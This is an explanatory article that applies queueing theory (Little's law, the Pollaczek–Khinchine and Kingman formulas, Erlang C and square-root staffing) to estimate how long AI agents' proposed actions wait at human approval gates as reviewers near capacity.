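# Queueing delay in human review gates: how waiting grows as reviewers near capacity

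## What a human review gate is and how its load is measured

A human review gate is a step at which an AI agent's output or proposed action waits for a person's decision before it takes effect. An AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that carries out a task in several steps and uses tools such as a payment system or an e-mail account. Companies put gates in front of actions where a mistake could be serious. *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, a guide for agent developers from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, lists payments, deletions and messages to outsiders among these actions. Gates add delay, and when reviewers are already busy, a small rise in requests can multiply the wait.

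An online shop might use an agent to answer complaints and propose refunds. Refunds up to $100 go out immediately. For anything larger, a clerk reads the complaint, checks the order and approves or rejects the payment. This arrangement is fairly ordinary; for example, sample code in *Function tools*, part of the documentation for Google's agent-building kit, sets up an agent that pays employees' expense claims below $100 on its own and asks a manager about larger ones.

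If the agent handles 40 claims an hour and one in four is above the limit, the *review share* (f) is 25% and the *arrival rate* (λ), the average number of items that reach the gate per hour, is 10. The clerk's *review time* (s) averages five minutes a claim, so the clerk can decide at most 12 claims an hour. This maximum is the gate's *capacity*, which is c/s with c reviewers. The *utilisation* (ρ) is the arrival rate divided by the capacity, here 10/12 or about 83%, so the clerk spends 50 minutes of every hour reviewing. The claims waiting at a given moment form the *backlog*, and the *wait* (W) is the average time a claim spends in the queue before the clerk opens it.

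The review share is one of the easier quantities to change, because the shop controls it directly through the limit. Another Google sample sends only reimbursements above 1,000 to a manager. A shop that raised its limit to that level would presumably send far fewer claims to the gate, without anyone working faster.

Queueing theory began in 1909, when Agner Krarup Erlang, an engineer at the Copenhagen Telephone Exchange, published a paper that treated telephone calls as arriving at random. Hospitals, factories and computer networks have since adopted the method, and it applies just as well to a clerk reviewing a list of refunds.

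Queueing delay has become a pressing problem at review gates because agents produce outputs faster than people can read them. An agent can draft a reply in seconds, and a company can run many copies of it at once, but the reviewer reads no faster than before (measurements from a software company and from Anthropic come later). Besanson (2026) argues that agents are entering regulated work faster than the controls around them have matured. His design, *SARC*, builds legal obligations into the software that runs agents. It also ties the time allowed for a human response to the period in which an action can still be undone, so in his design a slow gate is a fault in the control itself as well as a nuisance.

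### The wait, the review and the paused agent

If the agent proposes a refund at 10:00 and the clerk opens it at 10:25 and approves it at 10:30, the claim has waited 25 minutes and the review has taken five. The *added latency* is the sum of the two, 30 minutes. Measuring them separately is useful because a second clerk would shorten the wait but not the review. An average over all the shop's claims can mislead, because it includes claims that skip review. If one claim in four goes to review and typically takes half an hour longer as a result, the average added latency is 7.5 minutes, even though no customer experiences a delay of that length.

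What the agent does while it waits for a decision depends on how the developer built the gate. OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* describes a software kit that halts the run when the agent tries to use a tool the developer has marked as needing approval. The kit returns a list of pending requests, and the developer's program shows them to a person, records the decisions and restarts the run where it left off. The developer can also write a rule that selects which calls need approval; in one sample, only e-mails with "refund" in the subject line do. Since a decision may take a while, the program can save the halted run and load it later. OpenAI advises storing a version marker with the saved run in case the agent's instructions or tools change before it restarts.

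Other gates let the agent keep working while a person decides. In Google's kit, the tool that asks for approval immediately returns a ticket with the status "pending". An older edition of Google's *Function tools* describes an agent that then moves on to other tasks. In the current edition, the run pauses at that point, and the developer's program chooses whether to continue with an interim answer or wait for the final one.

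This choice strongly affects how the queue grows. An agent that has stopped sends no further requests, so if ten agents each stop at their first request, the backlog can never exceed ten, and arrivals slow down as the gate fills. Agents that continue working keep adding requests however long the queue is. But stopping an agent halts only one run, and the business may keep starting new ones. The refund shop starts a new run for every customer, and customers keep complaining at the same rate, so the clerk's queue grows just as it would if no agent had paused.

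A task paused for review also uses little computing power, but whoever needs the result has to wait. Cloudflare offers a gate that can hold a task for months or years without keeping an agent running. Its sample code sends a reminder after four hours and escalates to a manager after a day, and a separate sample sets a seven-day limit. *Build Long-running AI agents that pause, resume, and never lose context* (Saboo and Dong, 2026) describes business processes such as hiring and invoice disputes as mostly idle time, in which an agent sits dormant until somebody signs.

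### Little's law

The backlog and the wait are two views of the same thing, and a short formula connects them:

average number waiting = arrival rate × average wait

If 9 requests arrive at a gate each day and each waits 2 days, then 18 are waiting on average, 9 from the last day and 9 from the day before. This formula, arrival rate times average wait, is known as Little's law after John Little, who published a proof in 1961.

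Little and Graves (2008), in *Little's Law*, stress how little it requires. It holds for any number of reviewers and any order of service, and it needs no assumption about the distribution of review times or of the gaps between arrivals. The reason is that the law is a matter of counting. Pick a period of length T in which N requests arrive, and add up all the time that requests spend waiting in it; call the total A. The average wait is A/N. The average number waiting is A/T, because an hour in which three requests are waiting adds exactly three request-hours to the total. The arrival rate is N/T. Multiply the arrival rate by the average wait and N cancels:

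(N/T) × (A/N) = A/T

Little (2011), in *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary*, gives a physical explanation of the law: each customer standing in line adds to the queue's length while also accumulating waiting time. The law doesn't depend on when requests arrive or how long each review takes. If the queue is empty at the start and end of the day, the law is exact for that day, even if the morning was busy and the afternoon quiet.

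The law is useful for calculating whichever of the three numbers is hardest to observe. Little and Graves give the example of a student who receives 50 e-mails a day that need an answer and has an average of 150 unanswered ones in her inbox. She therefore takes three days to reply on average, a figure found without timing any messages. A manager can do the same with the list of pending approvals at a gate. The law also applies to parts of a system. For the refund clerk, 10 claims an hour and a wait of 25 minutes mean about 4.2 claims in the queue. At the clerk's desk alone, where each claim spends five minutes, the law gives 10 × 5/60, or an average of 0.83 claims under review, which equals the clerk's utilisation. Poole's *Queues and You*, a talk for engineers who run computer systems, presents this as the law's second form.

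Little's law links the wait to the backlog, so someone has to measure one to calculate the other. Predicting either from the utilisation takes another formula, which the next section explains.

### Why requests wait when the clerk has time to spare

It is tempting to think that a gate with more capacity than demand has no queue. That would be true if requests came like clockwork. Let six claims arrive in an hour, one every ten minutes, and let each take exactly five minutes to review. The clerk finishes each claim five minutes before the next one appears, and nobody waits. Now let the same six claims arrive unevenly:

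| Claim | Arrives | Review starts | Review ends | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9:00 | 9:00 | 9:05 | 0 min |
| 2 | 9:01 | 9:05 | 9:10 | 4 min |
| 3 | 9:02 | 9:10 | 9:15 | 8 min |
| 4 | 9:30 | 9:30 | 9:35 | 0 min |
| 5 | 9:31 | 9:35 | 9:40 | 4 min |
| 6 | 9:38 | 9:40 | 9:45 | 2 min |

The clerk works for 30 minutes in both versions, a utilisation of 50%, but in the second the claims wait a total of 18 minutes, or three minutes each. This agrees with Little's law, since 18 minutes of waiting over an hour means an average of 0.3 claims waiting, which equals 0.1 arrivals a minute times three minutes. The claims wait because the clerk cannot store idle time, so the free quarter of an hour after 9:15 does not help the claims that piled up at 9:02.

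Irregular reviews have the same effect. With claims ten minutes apart again, one complicated case that takes 22 minutes makes the next three wait 12, 7 and 2 minutes. Poole uses animations of a system at 80% utilisation to show that variation in either arrivals or service times is enough to produce a queue, and notes that most real systems have both.

*Queue Nonlinearity*, a short note on the simplest queueing model, explains that spare capacity clears a queue after a burst. Suppose a burst leaves four extra claims on the clerk's list, and the clerk can handle 12 an hour. With 6 arrivals an hour, the backlog shrinks by six claims an hour and clears in about 40 minutes. With 10 arrivals an hour it takes two hours to clear, and with 11 it takes four, and by then another burst has probably come.

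### The limit at full utilisation

At 12 arrivals an hour, the clerk can keep up only if the work is perfectly regular. With any randomness, the clerk is occasionally idle for a few minutes and has no spare capacity to make up the lost time, so the backlog tends to grow without leveling off. If the agent's claims rise from 40 to 56 an hour and the limit stays at $100, 14 claims an hour reach a clerk who can decide 12. The backlog grows by two an hour, reaching 16 by the end of an eight-hour day and 80 by the end of a five-day week. A claim that arrives then waits 6 hours and 40 minutes of working time, and one that arrives a week later waits twice as long.

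It makes no sense to ask for the average wait at such a gate, because the answer depends on how long the gate has been running. Queueing theorists say that the queue has no *steady state*, the long-run condition in which its averages stop changing. A steady state exists only if utilisation is below one. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* (2026) applies this stability condition to a classifier that passes a case to human experts whenever it cannot settle on exactly one answer. In the terms used here, the condition is:

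ρ = (outputs per hour × f) / (c/s) < 1

The condition also limits the share of claims the shop can send to review. At 40 claims an hour, the shop has to send its one clerk fewer than 30% of them, and at 56 an hour, fewer than about 21%. Similarly, when expert time is short, the classifier in the 2026 paper allows a somewhat higher error rate so that it hands over fewer cases.

*Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for institutions that have to review AI output, fixes the total time that reviewers may spend in each period, for instance 100 hours a week. If the demand for review grows at a steady compound rate, the backlog stays bounded only if the share of demand that the institution admits falls towards zero at the same rate. If demand doubled every year, an institution that can review everything today could review half of it next year and an eighth of it in three years, assuming that each review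 took as long as it does now. Hiring or reading faster could delay this decline for a while, but the proposal fixes reviewers' hours because, on its account, a bounded load keeps review substantive.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations whose agents interact with one another, recommends setting a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer and tracking measures such as the age of the approval queue and the number of approvals per hour. A rising queue age is a sign that reviewers are nearing their limit. A high approval rate is ambiguous, since the reviewers may be efficient or may have stopped reading. This is presumably why the framework also has organisations plant known errors in the queue and count how many the reviewers catch. When the load passes the maximum, the framework requires the system to slow down, pause low-priority agents or add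 reviewers. The maximum has to be below full utilisation, and how far below depends on how steeply the wait grows as utilisation rises.

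## One reviewer: how the wait grows as the gate fills

The refund clerk can decide 12 claims an hour. When 10 arrive an hour, the simplest queueing model gives an average wait of 25 minutes. The model assumes that claims arrive at random and that the time needed to decide each one varies randomly.

First, claims arrive at random, so the chance that one arrives in the next minute is always the same, however many came in the last ten minutes. This is a Poisson process, and it is a fair description of complaints from many customers who act independently. Second, review times are exponential, which means the clerk is as likely to finish in the next minute whether the review has just begun or has already lasted 15 minutes. With an average of five minutes, about 63% of reviews are shorter than average and 5% last more than 15 minutes.

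A new claim has to wait for everything already at the gate, which includes the claims in the queue and the one on the clerk's desk, if there is one. Call their average number N. Each takes five minutes on average, and this is true even of the claim on the desk, because an exponential review has the same expected time left no matter how long it has been going on. So:

W = N × s

Little's law provides a second equation. A claim spends W + s at the gate as a whole, and therefore:

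N = λ × (W + s)

Putting the second equation into the first gives W = λs × (W + s). With one reviewer, λs is the utilisation, so W = ρ(W + s), and solving for W gives:

W = s × ρ/(1 − ρ)

The derivation assumes that the average number of claims a new arrival finds equals the average number over time. Random arrivals guarantee this, but other arrival patterns may not. When claims arrived at regular intervals, the clerk was busy half the time, yet each new claim found no others ahead of it.

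| Claims per hour | Utilisation | Average wait | Average backlog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50% | 5 min | 0.5 |
| 9.6 | 80% | 20 min | 3.2 |
| 10.8 | 90% | 45 min | 8.1 |
| 11.4 | 95% | 95 min | 18 |
| 11.88 | 99% | 495 min | 98 |

The wait grows by 25 minutes between 80% and 90% utilisation, more than it grows between 0% and 80%. *Queue Nonlinearity* points out that managers tend to assume 90% is only slightly worse than 80%, and recommends staying below 80–85% wherever short delays matter. That advice is sensible for the clerk, whose claims would wait 28 minutes at 85%. But the wait is also proportional to the review time, so if a lawyer needs two hours for each contract, contracts would wait more than 11 hours at 85%.

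It is therefore better to start from the delay that the business can accept. Turning the formula around gives the highest utilisation that meets a target:

ρ = W/(W + s)

To keep the average wait to 15 minutes, the clerk can be busy at most 75% of the time, or reviewing nine claims an hour. The shop's agent handles 40 claims an hour, so the review share can be at most 22.5%. The stability condition alone would allow any share below 30%.

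### The cost of one more claim

The slope of the curve is s/(1 − ρ)². One more percentage point of utilisation adds about 12 seconds to the average wait at 50%, five minutes at 90% and 20 minutes at 95%. Halving the clerk's spare capacity roughly doubles the average wait and quadruples the amount the next claim adds to it.

Most of that effect falls on other people's claims. Suppose arrivals rise from six an hour to seven. The average wait goes from five minutes to seven, so the additional claim waits seven minutes and six others each wait two minutes longer, which adds 19 minutes of waiting in total. If arrivals rise from 10 to 11 instead, the average wait goes from 25 minutes to 55. The additional claim waits 55 minutes and ten others each wait 30 minutes longer, which adds almost six hours. In both cases, whoever decides to send the clerk one more kind of claim probably thinks of it as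 five minutes' work.

Review time has a similar effect because it enters the formula twice, once directly and once through the utilisation. At 10 claims an hour, raising the average review from five minutes to five and a half increases the wait from 25 minutes to about an hour. An average of four minutes would cut the wait to eight minutes. *Queue & AI* (2026), which models AI drafts waiting for human attention, concludes that examining any single draft closely adds more delay when the queue is congested.

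### Uneven review times

Exponential review times make the algebra easy, but real reviews may follow another pattern. Suppose that 80% of claims are routine and take one minute, while the other 20% need a call to the warehouse and take 21 minutes. The average is still five minutes (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 21), and at 10.8 claims an hour the clerk is still busy 90% of the time, but the average wait rises from 45 minutes to about 80.

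This is because a new claim is more likely to arrive during a long review than a short one. Only one review in five is long, but long reviews take up 84% of the clerk's working time. If the clerk is busy when a claim arrives, there is therefore an 84% chance that the current review is a 21-minute one, with 10.5 minutes left on average, and a 16% chance that it is a one-minute one, with half a minute left on average. The overall average time left is 8.9 minutes, which is longer than the average review.

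*The M/G/1 system*, a chapter of lecture notes on production systems, uses this remaining time to find the wait for any pattern of review times. If R is the average time left on a review in progress, a new claim waits for the backlog, at s minutes each, and with probability ρ it also waits for R:

W = (average backlog × s) + ρR

By Little's law, the average backlog is λW. Substituting this into the equation gives W = ρR/(1 − ρ). For the clerk who is busy 90% of the time, the average wait is 9 × 8.9 minutes, or about 80 minutes.

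Virtamo, in *M/G/1 queue*, calculates R with a graph of the time left on the current review. The line jumps up when a review starts and slopes down to zero as it proceeds, so each review draws a triangle whose height and base both equal its length. The area is half the length squared, which means that one 21-minute review contributes as much as 441 one-minute reviews. Averaging the triangles gives the *Pollaczek–Khinchine formula*, which Felix Pollaczek published in 1930 and Aleksandr Khinchin derived in a different way two years later:

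W = s × ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + variability of review times)/2

Variability here is the variance divided by the square of the mean. Exponential times have a variability of 1, so the last factor is 1 and the formula reduces to the earlier one. In the example of short and long claims, the variance is 64 and the square of the mean is 25, so the variability is 2.56 and the factor is 1.78. If every review took exactly five minutes, the variability would be zero and the wait would be half as long as with exponential times.

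| Utilisation | Every review takes 5 min | Exponential, average 5 min | 80% take 1 min, 20% take 21 min |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.5 min | 5 min | 9 min |
| 80% | 10 min | 20 min | 36 min |
| 90% | 22.5 min | 45 min | 80 min |
| 95% | 47.5 min | 95 min | 169 min |

Only the mean and the variance of the review times matter for the average wait, so a manager can estimate it from a modest sample of timed reviews. According to the lecture notes, the variability of processing times is below 1 in most factories. It may well be higher at a review gate, because obvious approvals and doubtful cases often share one list.

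The example also shows why the review share can be a poor guide to delay. If the shop found a safe way to let all the one-minute claims through, the gate would receive four fifths fewer claims, but the clerk's work would fall by only 16%. Utilisation would drop from 90% to about 76%, and the wait from 80 minutes to about 33. Removing the long claims instead, which are only a fifth of the total, would almost eliminate the wait, but those are probably the claims that most need a person.

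### Agents that submit in bursts

The Pollaczek–Khinchine formula still assumes that claims arrive at random. In 1961 the mathematician John Kingman published an approximation that drops this assumption by adding the variability of the gaps between arrivals:

W ≈ s × ρ/(1 − ρ) × (variability of gaps + variability of review times)/2

Gap variability is 1 for random arrivals and 0 for perfectly regular ones. *Diffusion approximation for stationary analysis of queues and their networks* (2014) describes how Kingman derived the approximation by rescaling the wait as utilisation approaches one and finding the distribution it converges to. The approximation is therefore most reliable when the gate is nearly full and less reliable when it is quiet.

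Kingman also proved an upper limit on the average wait that holds at any utilisation below 100%. *Simple and explicit bounds for multi-server queues with 1/(1−ρ) scaling* (2017) attributes the limit's popularity to its simplicity and its accuracy in heavy traffic. For the clerk with random arrivals and exponential reviews, the limit at 50% utilisation is 12.5 minutes, two and a half times the true average of 5 minutes. At 90% utilisation, the limit is about 50 minutes and the true average is 45. At 99%, the limit is 500 minutes and the true average is 495.

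AI systems seem to produce traffic that is burstier than random. *A Year in LLM Serving* (2026) reports that, over a year of requests to large language models, the gaps between requests had a coefficient of variation (the square root of variability) above 1 for most models. *A Controlled Experimental Evaluation of Configuration and Cache Architecture in LLM Serving* (2026) uses a coefficient of 1.5, or a variability of 2.25, in its test traffic for applications in which several agents work together, to match the burstiness others had reported in real use. If claims reached the clerk with gaps like that, Kingman's approximation would give a wait at 90% utilisation of about 73 minutes with exponential reviews and 108 with the mixture of short and long ones.

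These studies concern requests to computers, so their numbers may not apply to a human gate. Only some of an agent's actions need approval, and the combined stream of requests from many independent agents is usually closer to random than the stream from one agent. But an agent that works through a file of complaints and submits all its refunds at the end creates a burst, even if its requests to the language model were evenly spread.

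The size of such a burst matters a great deal. Assume that claims always arrive in groups of five, that the groups come at random, and that the clerk still gets 10.8 claims an hour. Within its own group, the average claim has two others ahead of it, which is ten minutes of work. The batch-arrival formula in *The M/G/1 system* divides this by the clerk's spare capacity, one tenth, and adds the result to the ordinary wait:

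45 + 10/0.1 = 145 minutes

At 50% utilisation, the same groups of five would raise the wait from 5 minutes to 25. Even a gate with few requests can therefore have noticeable delays if they arrive together.

Kingman's approximation overestimates the wait here, giving 225 minutes instead of 145. Four gaps out of five are zero and the fifth is long, so the measured variability is 9. The approximation treats each gap as independent of the last, but in this case a long gap always follows four zero gaps. *FineServe* (2026), which analyses requests to language models around the world, similarly argues that a common way of describing traffic by its gaps misses clusters of requests that arrive in the same instant. In some periods, the busiest 5% of seconds accounted for as much as 15–18% of an hour's requests.

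Dependence between gaps can also make the approximation too low. In *A Year in LLM Serving*, busy periods tended to follow busy periods for many of the bursty models. A clerk can catch up in the quiet spell after a single burst, but not when one burst follows another all morning. *An Approximate Queueing Model of LLM Inference Serving for SLO-Driven Autoscaling* (2026) cites a 213-day record of Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service in which the variability of the gaps changed sharply from one 20-minute window to the next. The paper's model still assumes random arrivals, and the paper acknowledges that the predicted waits are too short when traffic is bursty, especially near saturation. It keeps the assumption partly because its software re-measures the arrival rate at regular intervals and so adjusts to slower changes. The manager of a review gate could likewise re-estimate the arrival rate every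 hour or so and make some allowance for bursts.

Some bursts are avoidable. If ten agents start their daily run at 9:00 and finish at about the same time, staggering the starts would spread out their requests. Holding finished requests in a buffer and releasing them to the clerk one by one would not help, since they would wait in the buffer instead.

### The claims that wait longest

Averages hide the customers most likely to complain. With random arrivals and exponential reviews, and with the oldest claim always first, the chance of waiting longer than a time t is:

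P(wait > t) = ρ × e^(−(1 − ρ)t/s)

The factor ρ appears because a claim waits only if it arrives while the clerk is busy. Claims that have to wait do so for s/(1 − ρ) on average, or 50 minutes at 90% utilisation. Their waiting times are also exponentially distributed, so for a customer who cannot see the queue and has gone an hour without an answer, the expected further wait is still 50 minutes.

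| Utilisation | Claims with no wait | Median wait | Average wait | One claim in 20 waits longer than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 5 min | 23 min |
| 80% | 20% | 12 min | 20 min | 69 min |
| 90% | 10% | 29 min | 45 min | 2.4 hours |
| 95% | 5% | 64 min | 95 min | 4.9 hours |
| 99% | 1% | 5.7 hours | 8.3 hours | 25 hours |

At 90% utilization, half of all claims reach the clerk within 29 minutes, but one in 20 waits more than 2.4 hours and one in 100 waits more than 3.7. Uneven review times lengthen these waits. With the mixture of one-minute and 21-minute claims, one in 20 would wait more than about four hours.

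When a rule sets a deadline, the tail of the waiting-time distribution determines how many requests miss it. Cloudflare's sample code, for example, sends a reminder when a request has been pending for four hours. At 90% utilisation, fewer than one claim in 100 waits that long. At 95%, about one in 12 does, so a slightly busier clerk would get more than ten times as many reminders. If each reminder interrupts a review, the reminders could push utilisation up.

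### How long a queue takes to settle

All of these formulas describe a steady state, which a gate takes time to reach. A clerk who starts on Monday with an empty list has no backlog at 9:00, whatever the utilisation. The queue then builds up through chance bursts, and the closer the gate is to full, the longer it takes to reach the steady state.

*Series Jackson networks and non-crossing probabilities* (2008) gives the *relaxation time* of a queue with one server, which in the terms used here is:

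s/(1 − √ρ)²

The relaxation time is roughly how long the queue takes, after the early phase, to close 63% of its remaining distance to the steady state. For the clerk it is 7.5 hours at 80% utilisation, 32 hours at 90% and over 3,000 hours at 99%. The same paper shows that when work passes through several queues in a row, the slowest one determines the relaxation time. If a shop added a second approval by a much faster manager, its gate would therefore take no longer to settle.

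*An Empirical Investigation of the Transient Behavior of Stationary Queueing Systems* solves the equations for such queues numerically. At first, the queue's length depends heavily on its starting state. Later it approaches its long-run average along an exponential curve, regardless of that state. *On the rate of convergence to stationarity of the M/M/N queue* (2010) credits Philip Morse with an exact solution for the early phase of the one-server queue, but notes that people commonly use the steady state as an approximation because it is much simpler.

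The approximation can be far off for a review gate. The table compares the formula with the average wait over an eight-hour day that starts with an empty list, again assuming random arrivals and exponentially distributed review times.

| Utilisation | Steady-state wait | Wait on a day that starts empty | Relaxation time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20 min | about 15 min | 7.5 hours |
| 90% | 45 min | about 23 min | 32 hours |
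| 95% | 95 min | about 28 min | 130 hours |
| 99% | 495 min | about 33 min | 3,300 hours |

Within a single day, the waits at 90% and 99% utilisation differ by only about ten minutes. The gap becomes large when the backlog carries over from one day to the next, and even then it grows slowly, since 3,300 hours is more than 400 working days. A company that tested a gate for one week at 99% utilisation would measure an average wait of about an hour and a quarter and might conclude that the gate works. The steady-state figure of more than eight hours is more useful as a warning of where the wait is heading than as a forecast of next week's delay.

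A gate may never reach its steady state, because arrivals and review times change first. *Transient error approximation in a Lévy queue* (2016) makes this point about planning capacity for a limited period. It adds that even a queue that starts at its long-run average length will drift away from that average before returning.

When a gate starts with a large backlog, waits are longer than the formula predicts. In the week when 14 claims an hour reached the clerk, 80 were left over by Friday. If arrivals return to 10 an hour on Monday, the clerk can reduce the backlog by two claims an hour and will need about 40 hours, another full working week, to clear it. At 10.8 arrivals an hour, clearing it would take more than eight working days. The clerk is busy the whole time, but a dashboard that compares arrivals with capacity shows only 83% or 90% utilization.

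### An agent that works through the night

Unlike most reviewers, agents can work around the clock. Suppose the shop's agent sends 80 claims a day to the gate, evenly over 24 hours, and the clerk works from 9:00 to 17:00. The clerk can decide 96 claims in eight hours, so utilisation is again 83%. The steady-state formula would give a wait of 25 minutes, but the actual average is about 7.4 hours.

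In *Coping with Time-Varying Demand When Setting Staffing Requirements for a Service System*, Green, Kolesar and Whitt (2006) review ways of planning for demand that changes over the day, which standard queueing theory leaves out. They recommend a fluid model for queues that are overloaded for a long stretch. This model ignores chance and treats work as a liquid that flows in and out at steady rates. A gate with no reviewer on duty for 16 hours is an extreme case of such an overload.

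Claims arrive at 3.33 an hour. Between 17:00 and 9:00, nobody decides any, and the backlog climbs from zero to 53. From 9:00 the clerk decides 12 an hour while 3.33 more arrive, so the backlog shrinks by 8.67 an hour and reaches zero after about 6.2 hours, shortly after 15:00. Plotted over the day, it forms two triangles, and their areas give the total time that claims spend waiting:

- Night: ½ × 16 hours × 53.3 claims = 427 claim-hours
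- Day: ½ × 6.15 hours × 53.3 claims = 164 claim-hours

The waits total 591 claim-hours, an average of 7.4 hours for each of the 80 claims. Nearly all of this delay comes from the backlog that builds up overnight. A claim that arrives just after 17:00 waits 16 hours, even though it is first in line in the morning. One that arrives just before 9:00 has 53 others ahead of it and waits almost four and a half hours. The steady-state formula describes the queue only for claims that arrive between about 15:10 and 17:00, and at their low arrival rate it gives a wait of about two minutes.

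A faster clerk would make surprisingly little difference. If each review took two and a half minutes instead of five, the average wait would fall only to 6.2 hours. Even instant reviews would leave it at 5.3 hours, because claims that arrive in the evening would still wait until morning. Splitting the same eight hours of work into two four-hour shifts twelve hours apart would help much more, halving the average wait to 3.7 hours.

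The shop could also run the agent only while the clerk is at work. The 80 claims would then arrive at 10 an hour and wait 25 minutes or less. This removes the backlog at the gate and works well for tasks that can start at any time, such as a monthly check of old invoices. It is a poor solution for complaints, because a customer who complains at midnight still gets no answer until the morning.

The fluid model becomes less reliable as the clerk has less spare time each day. With 92 claims a day, 96% of capacity, it gives an average wait of 7.8 hours, hardly more than before. But the clerk would clear the list only half an hour before going home, and a few long claims would leave some for the next day. Random variation then matters again, and the backlog can build up from day to day as the steady-state formula describes.

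If the agent runs seven days a week and the clerk works five, 560 claims arrive each week and the clerk can decide at most 480. The weekend arrivals make the backlog grow by at least 80 claims a week, even though the clerk can decide more claims each working day than arrive that day.

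## A team that reviews a share of outputs: delay and cost per decision

Suppose an insurer uses an agent to read repair quotes from garages and propose how much to pay. The agent handles 60 quotes an hour. Some of its proposals take effect immediately, and the rest go onto one list for a team of five clerks. A clerk takes five minutes on average to review a proposal. The garage can't start the repair until it has an answer.

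From here on, λ counts all of the agent's outputs, so f × λ of them reach the gate each hour. The utilisation is then:

ρ = f × λ × s/c

The five clerks can decide 60 quotes an hour, as many as the agent produces, so their utilisation equals the review share. If 90% of quotes go to the clerks, they are busy 90% of the time.

The formula multiplies review share by review time, so sending 10% fewer quotes to the gate lowers utilisation as much as cutting the time per review by 10%. *Flow-by-Flow* measures the load on reviewers as the number of items times the time each one takes, and tracks the growth of both. Their growth compounds, so if the number of quotes under review rose by 20% a year and the time to check each one rose by 10% a year, the load would rise by 32% a year. A team at 80% utilisation would then run out of capacity in under ten months.

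### The chance that every clerk is busy

A quote waits only if all five clerks are busy when it arrives. The *Erlang C formula* gives the probability of this, assuming random arrivals and exponential review times, as in the simplest one-reviewer model.

In the steady state, the number of quotes at the gate rises from k − 1 to k as often as it falls back. Quotes arrive at a rate of fλ an hour, and when k are at the gate, k clerks are at work and finish them at a rate of k/s an hour. Having k quotes at the gate is therefore R/k times as likely as having k − 1, where R = fλs is the *load*, the average number of clerks at work. Beyond five quotes, only five clerks can work, so each additional quote multiplies the likelihood by R/5, the utilisation.

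At a review share of 80%, the load is 4. If an empty gate has a likelihood of 1, then one, two, three and four quotes have likelihoods of 4, 8, 10.7 and 10.7. Five quotes have 8.5, and five or more together have 8.5/(1 − 0.8), or 42.7. The total is 77, so all five clerks are busy 55% of the time. For any team:

C = T/(T + 1 + R + R²/2! + … + R^(c−1)/(c−1)!), where T = (R^c/c!)/(1 − ρ)

While all the clerks are busy, they finish quotes at the same rate as one clerk who works c times as fast. A quote that has to wait therefore does so for s/(c(1 − ρ)) on average, and the average over all reviewed quotes is:

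W = C × s/(c × (1 − ρ))

| Review share | Quotes reviewed per hour | Chance that all five clerks are busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30 | 13% | 0.3 min |
| 70% | 42 | 38% | 1.3 min |
| 80% | 48 | 55% | 2.8 min |
| 90% | 54 | 76% | 7.6 min |
| 96% | 57.6 | 90% | 22.5 min |
| 98% | 58.8 | 95% | 47.5 min |

As the clerks' utilization rises from 80% to 96%, the average wait grows eightfold, mostly because quotes that have to wait take five times as long to reach a clerk. The share of quotes that have to wait also grows, but it less than doubles. Uneven review times and bursts of quotes would make these waits longer, as they do for a single clerk.

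At a 96% share, cutting the average review from 5 minutes to 4.5 lowers utilisation to 86.4% and the wait from 22.5 minutes to about 4.5. The insurer could reach the same utilisation by lowering the review share to 86.4%, but almost six more quotes an hour would go out unchecked, and the wait would be 5 minutes because, at a given utilisation, it is proportional to the review time. If the share stayed at 96% and the average review took 13 seconds longer than 5 minutes, the team would be over capacity and the backlog would keep growing.

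### One list or five

The insurer could instead give each clerk a separate list and assign quotes to the lists at random. Each clerk would then be a one-person gate, and the average wait would be 20 minutes at an 80% share, 45 minutes at 90% and two hours at 96%. With the same clerks and workload, waits on the shared list are less than a fifth as long.

The shared list shortens the wait because it prevents one clerk from having nothing to do while another has six quotes waiting. Van Leeuwaarden, Mathijsen and Zwart (2017), in *Economies-of-scale in resource sharing systems*, point out that with a central queue, no server is idle while a job is waiting. Dealing the quotes out in turn to separate lists would help somewhat, because each clerk's quotes would arrive at more regular intervals. At a 90% share, the wait would still be about 26 minutes, more than three times as long as with the shared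 list.

Pooling can lengthen waits if it makes reviews slower. Suppose each clerk used to handle the same garages every day, and unfamiliar garages add 10% to the average review time. At an 80% share, the wait would still be much shorter on the shared list, at 6.6 minutes compared with 20 on separate lists. At 90%, however, the slower reviews would push utilisation to 99% and the wait to about 107 minutes, compared with 45 on separate lists. A manager should therefore time some reviews of unfamiliar work before merging the lists of busy specialists.

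### How many clerks a larger team needs

A larger team can be busier for the same delay. If the agent's volume quadruples to 240 quotes an hour, with 80% still going to review, the load rises from 4 to 16. The insurer doesn't need 20 clerks to keep the same chance of an immediate review. It needs about 18, according to the *square-root staffing rule*:

c = R + β√R

The rule adds a margin of β standard deviations to the load R. With unlimited clerks, the number of quotes under review would vary around R with a standard deviation of √R, because random fluctuations in arrivals partly cancel out in large numbers. The original team of five has one clerk more than its load of 4, and the standard deviation is 2, so its β is 0.5.

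| Quotes per hour | Load | Clerks | Utilisation | Chance of waiting | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4 | 5 | 80% | 55% | 2.8 min |
| 240 | 16 | 18 | 89% | 53% | 1.3 min |
| 960 | 64 | 68 | 94% | 52% | 39 sec |

Erlang described the rule in 1924. *Heavy-tailed queues in the Halfin-Whitt regime* (2017) credits him and David Jagerman with the early work, and Shlomo Halfin and Ward Whitt with the formal theory, published in 1981 as *Heavy-Traffic Limits for Queues with Many Exponential Servers*. Halfin and Whitt showed that as a system grows, the chance of waiting approaches a value strictly between zero and one only if the margin grows with the square root of the load. That value is about 50% when β = 0.5.

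Van Leeuwaarden and colleagues compare the rule with two simpler ones, which add either a fixed number of servers or a fixed percentage. The insurer's largest team has a load of 64, so a fixed margin of one clerk means 65 clerks. About 86% of reviewed quotes would have to wait, and the average wait across all reviewed quotes would be 4.3 minutes. With a fixed margin of 25%, or 80 clerks, only about 3% of quotes would wait, but the clerks would be idle a fifth of the time.

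The theory concerns very large systems, but *The restricted Erlang-R Queue* (2016), which applies the rule to nurses, notes that the approximations are already accurate for small ones. For five clerks, the theory's limiting value of 50% is close enough to the exact 55% for planning, although rounding to a whole number of clerks matters more in a small team.

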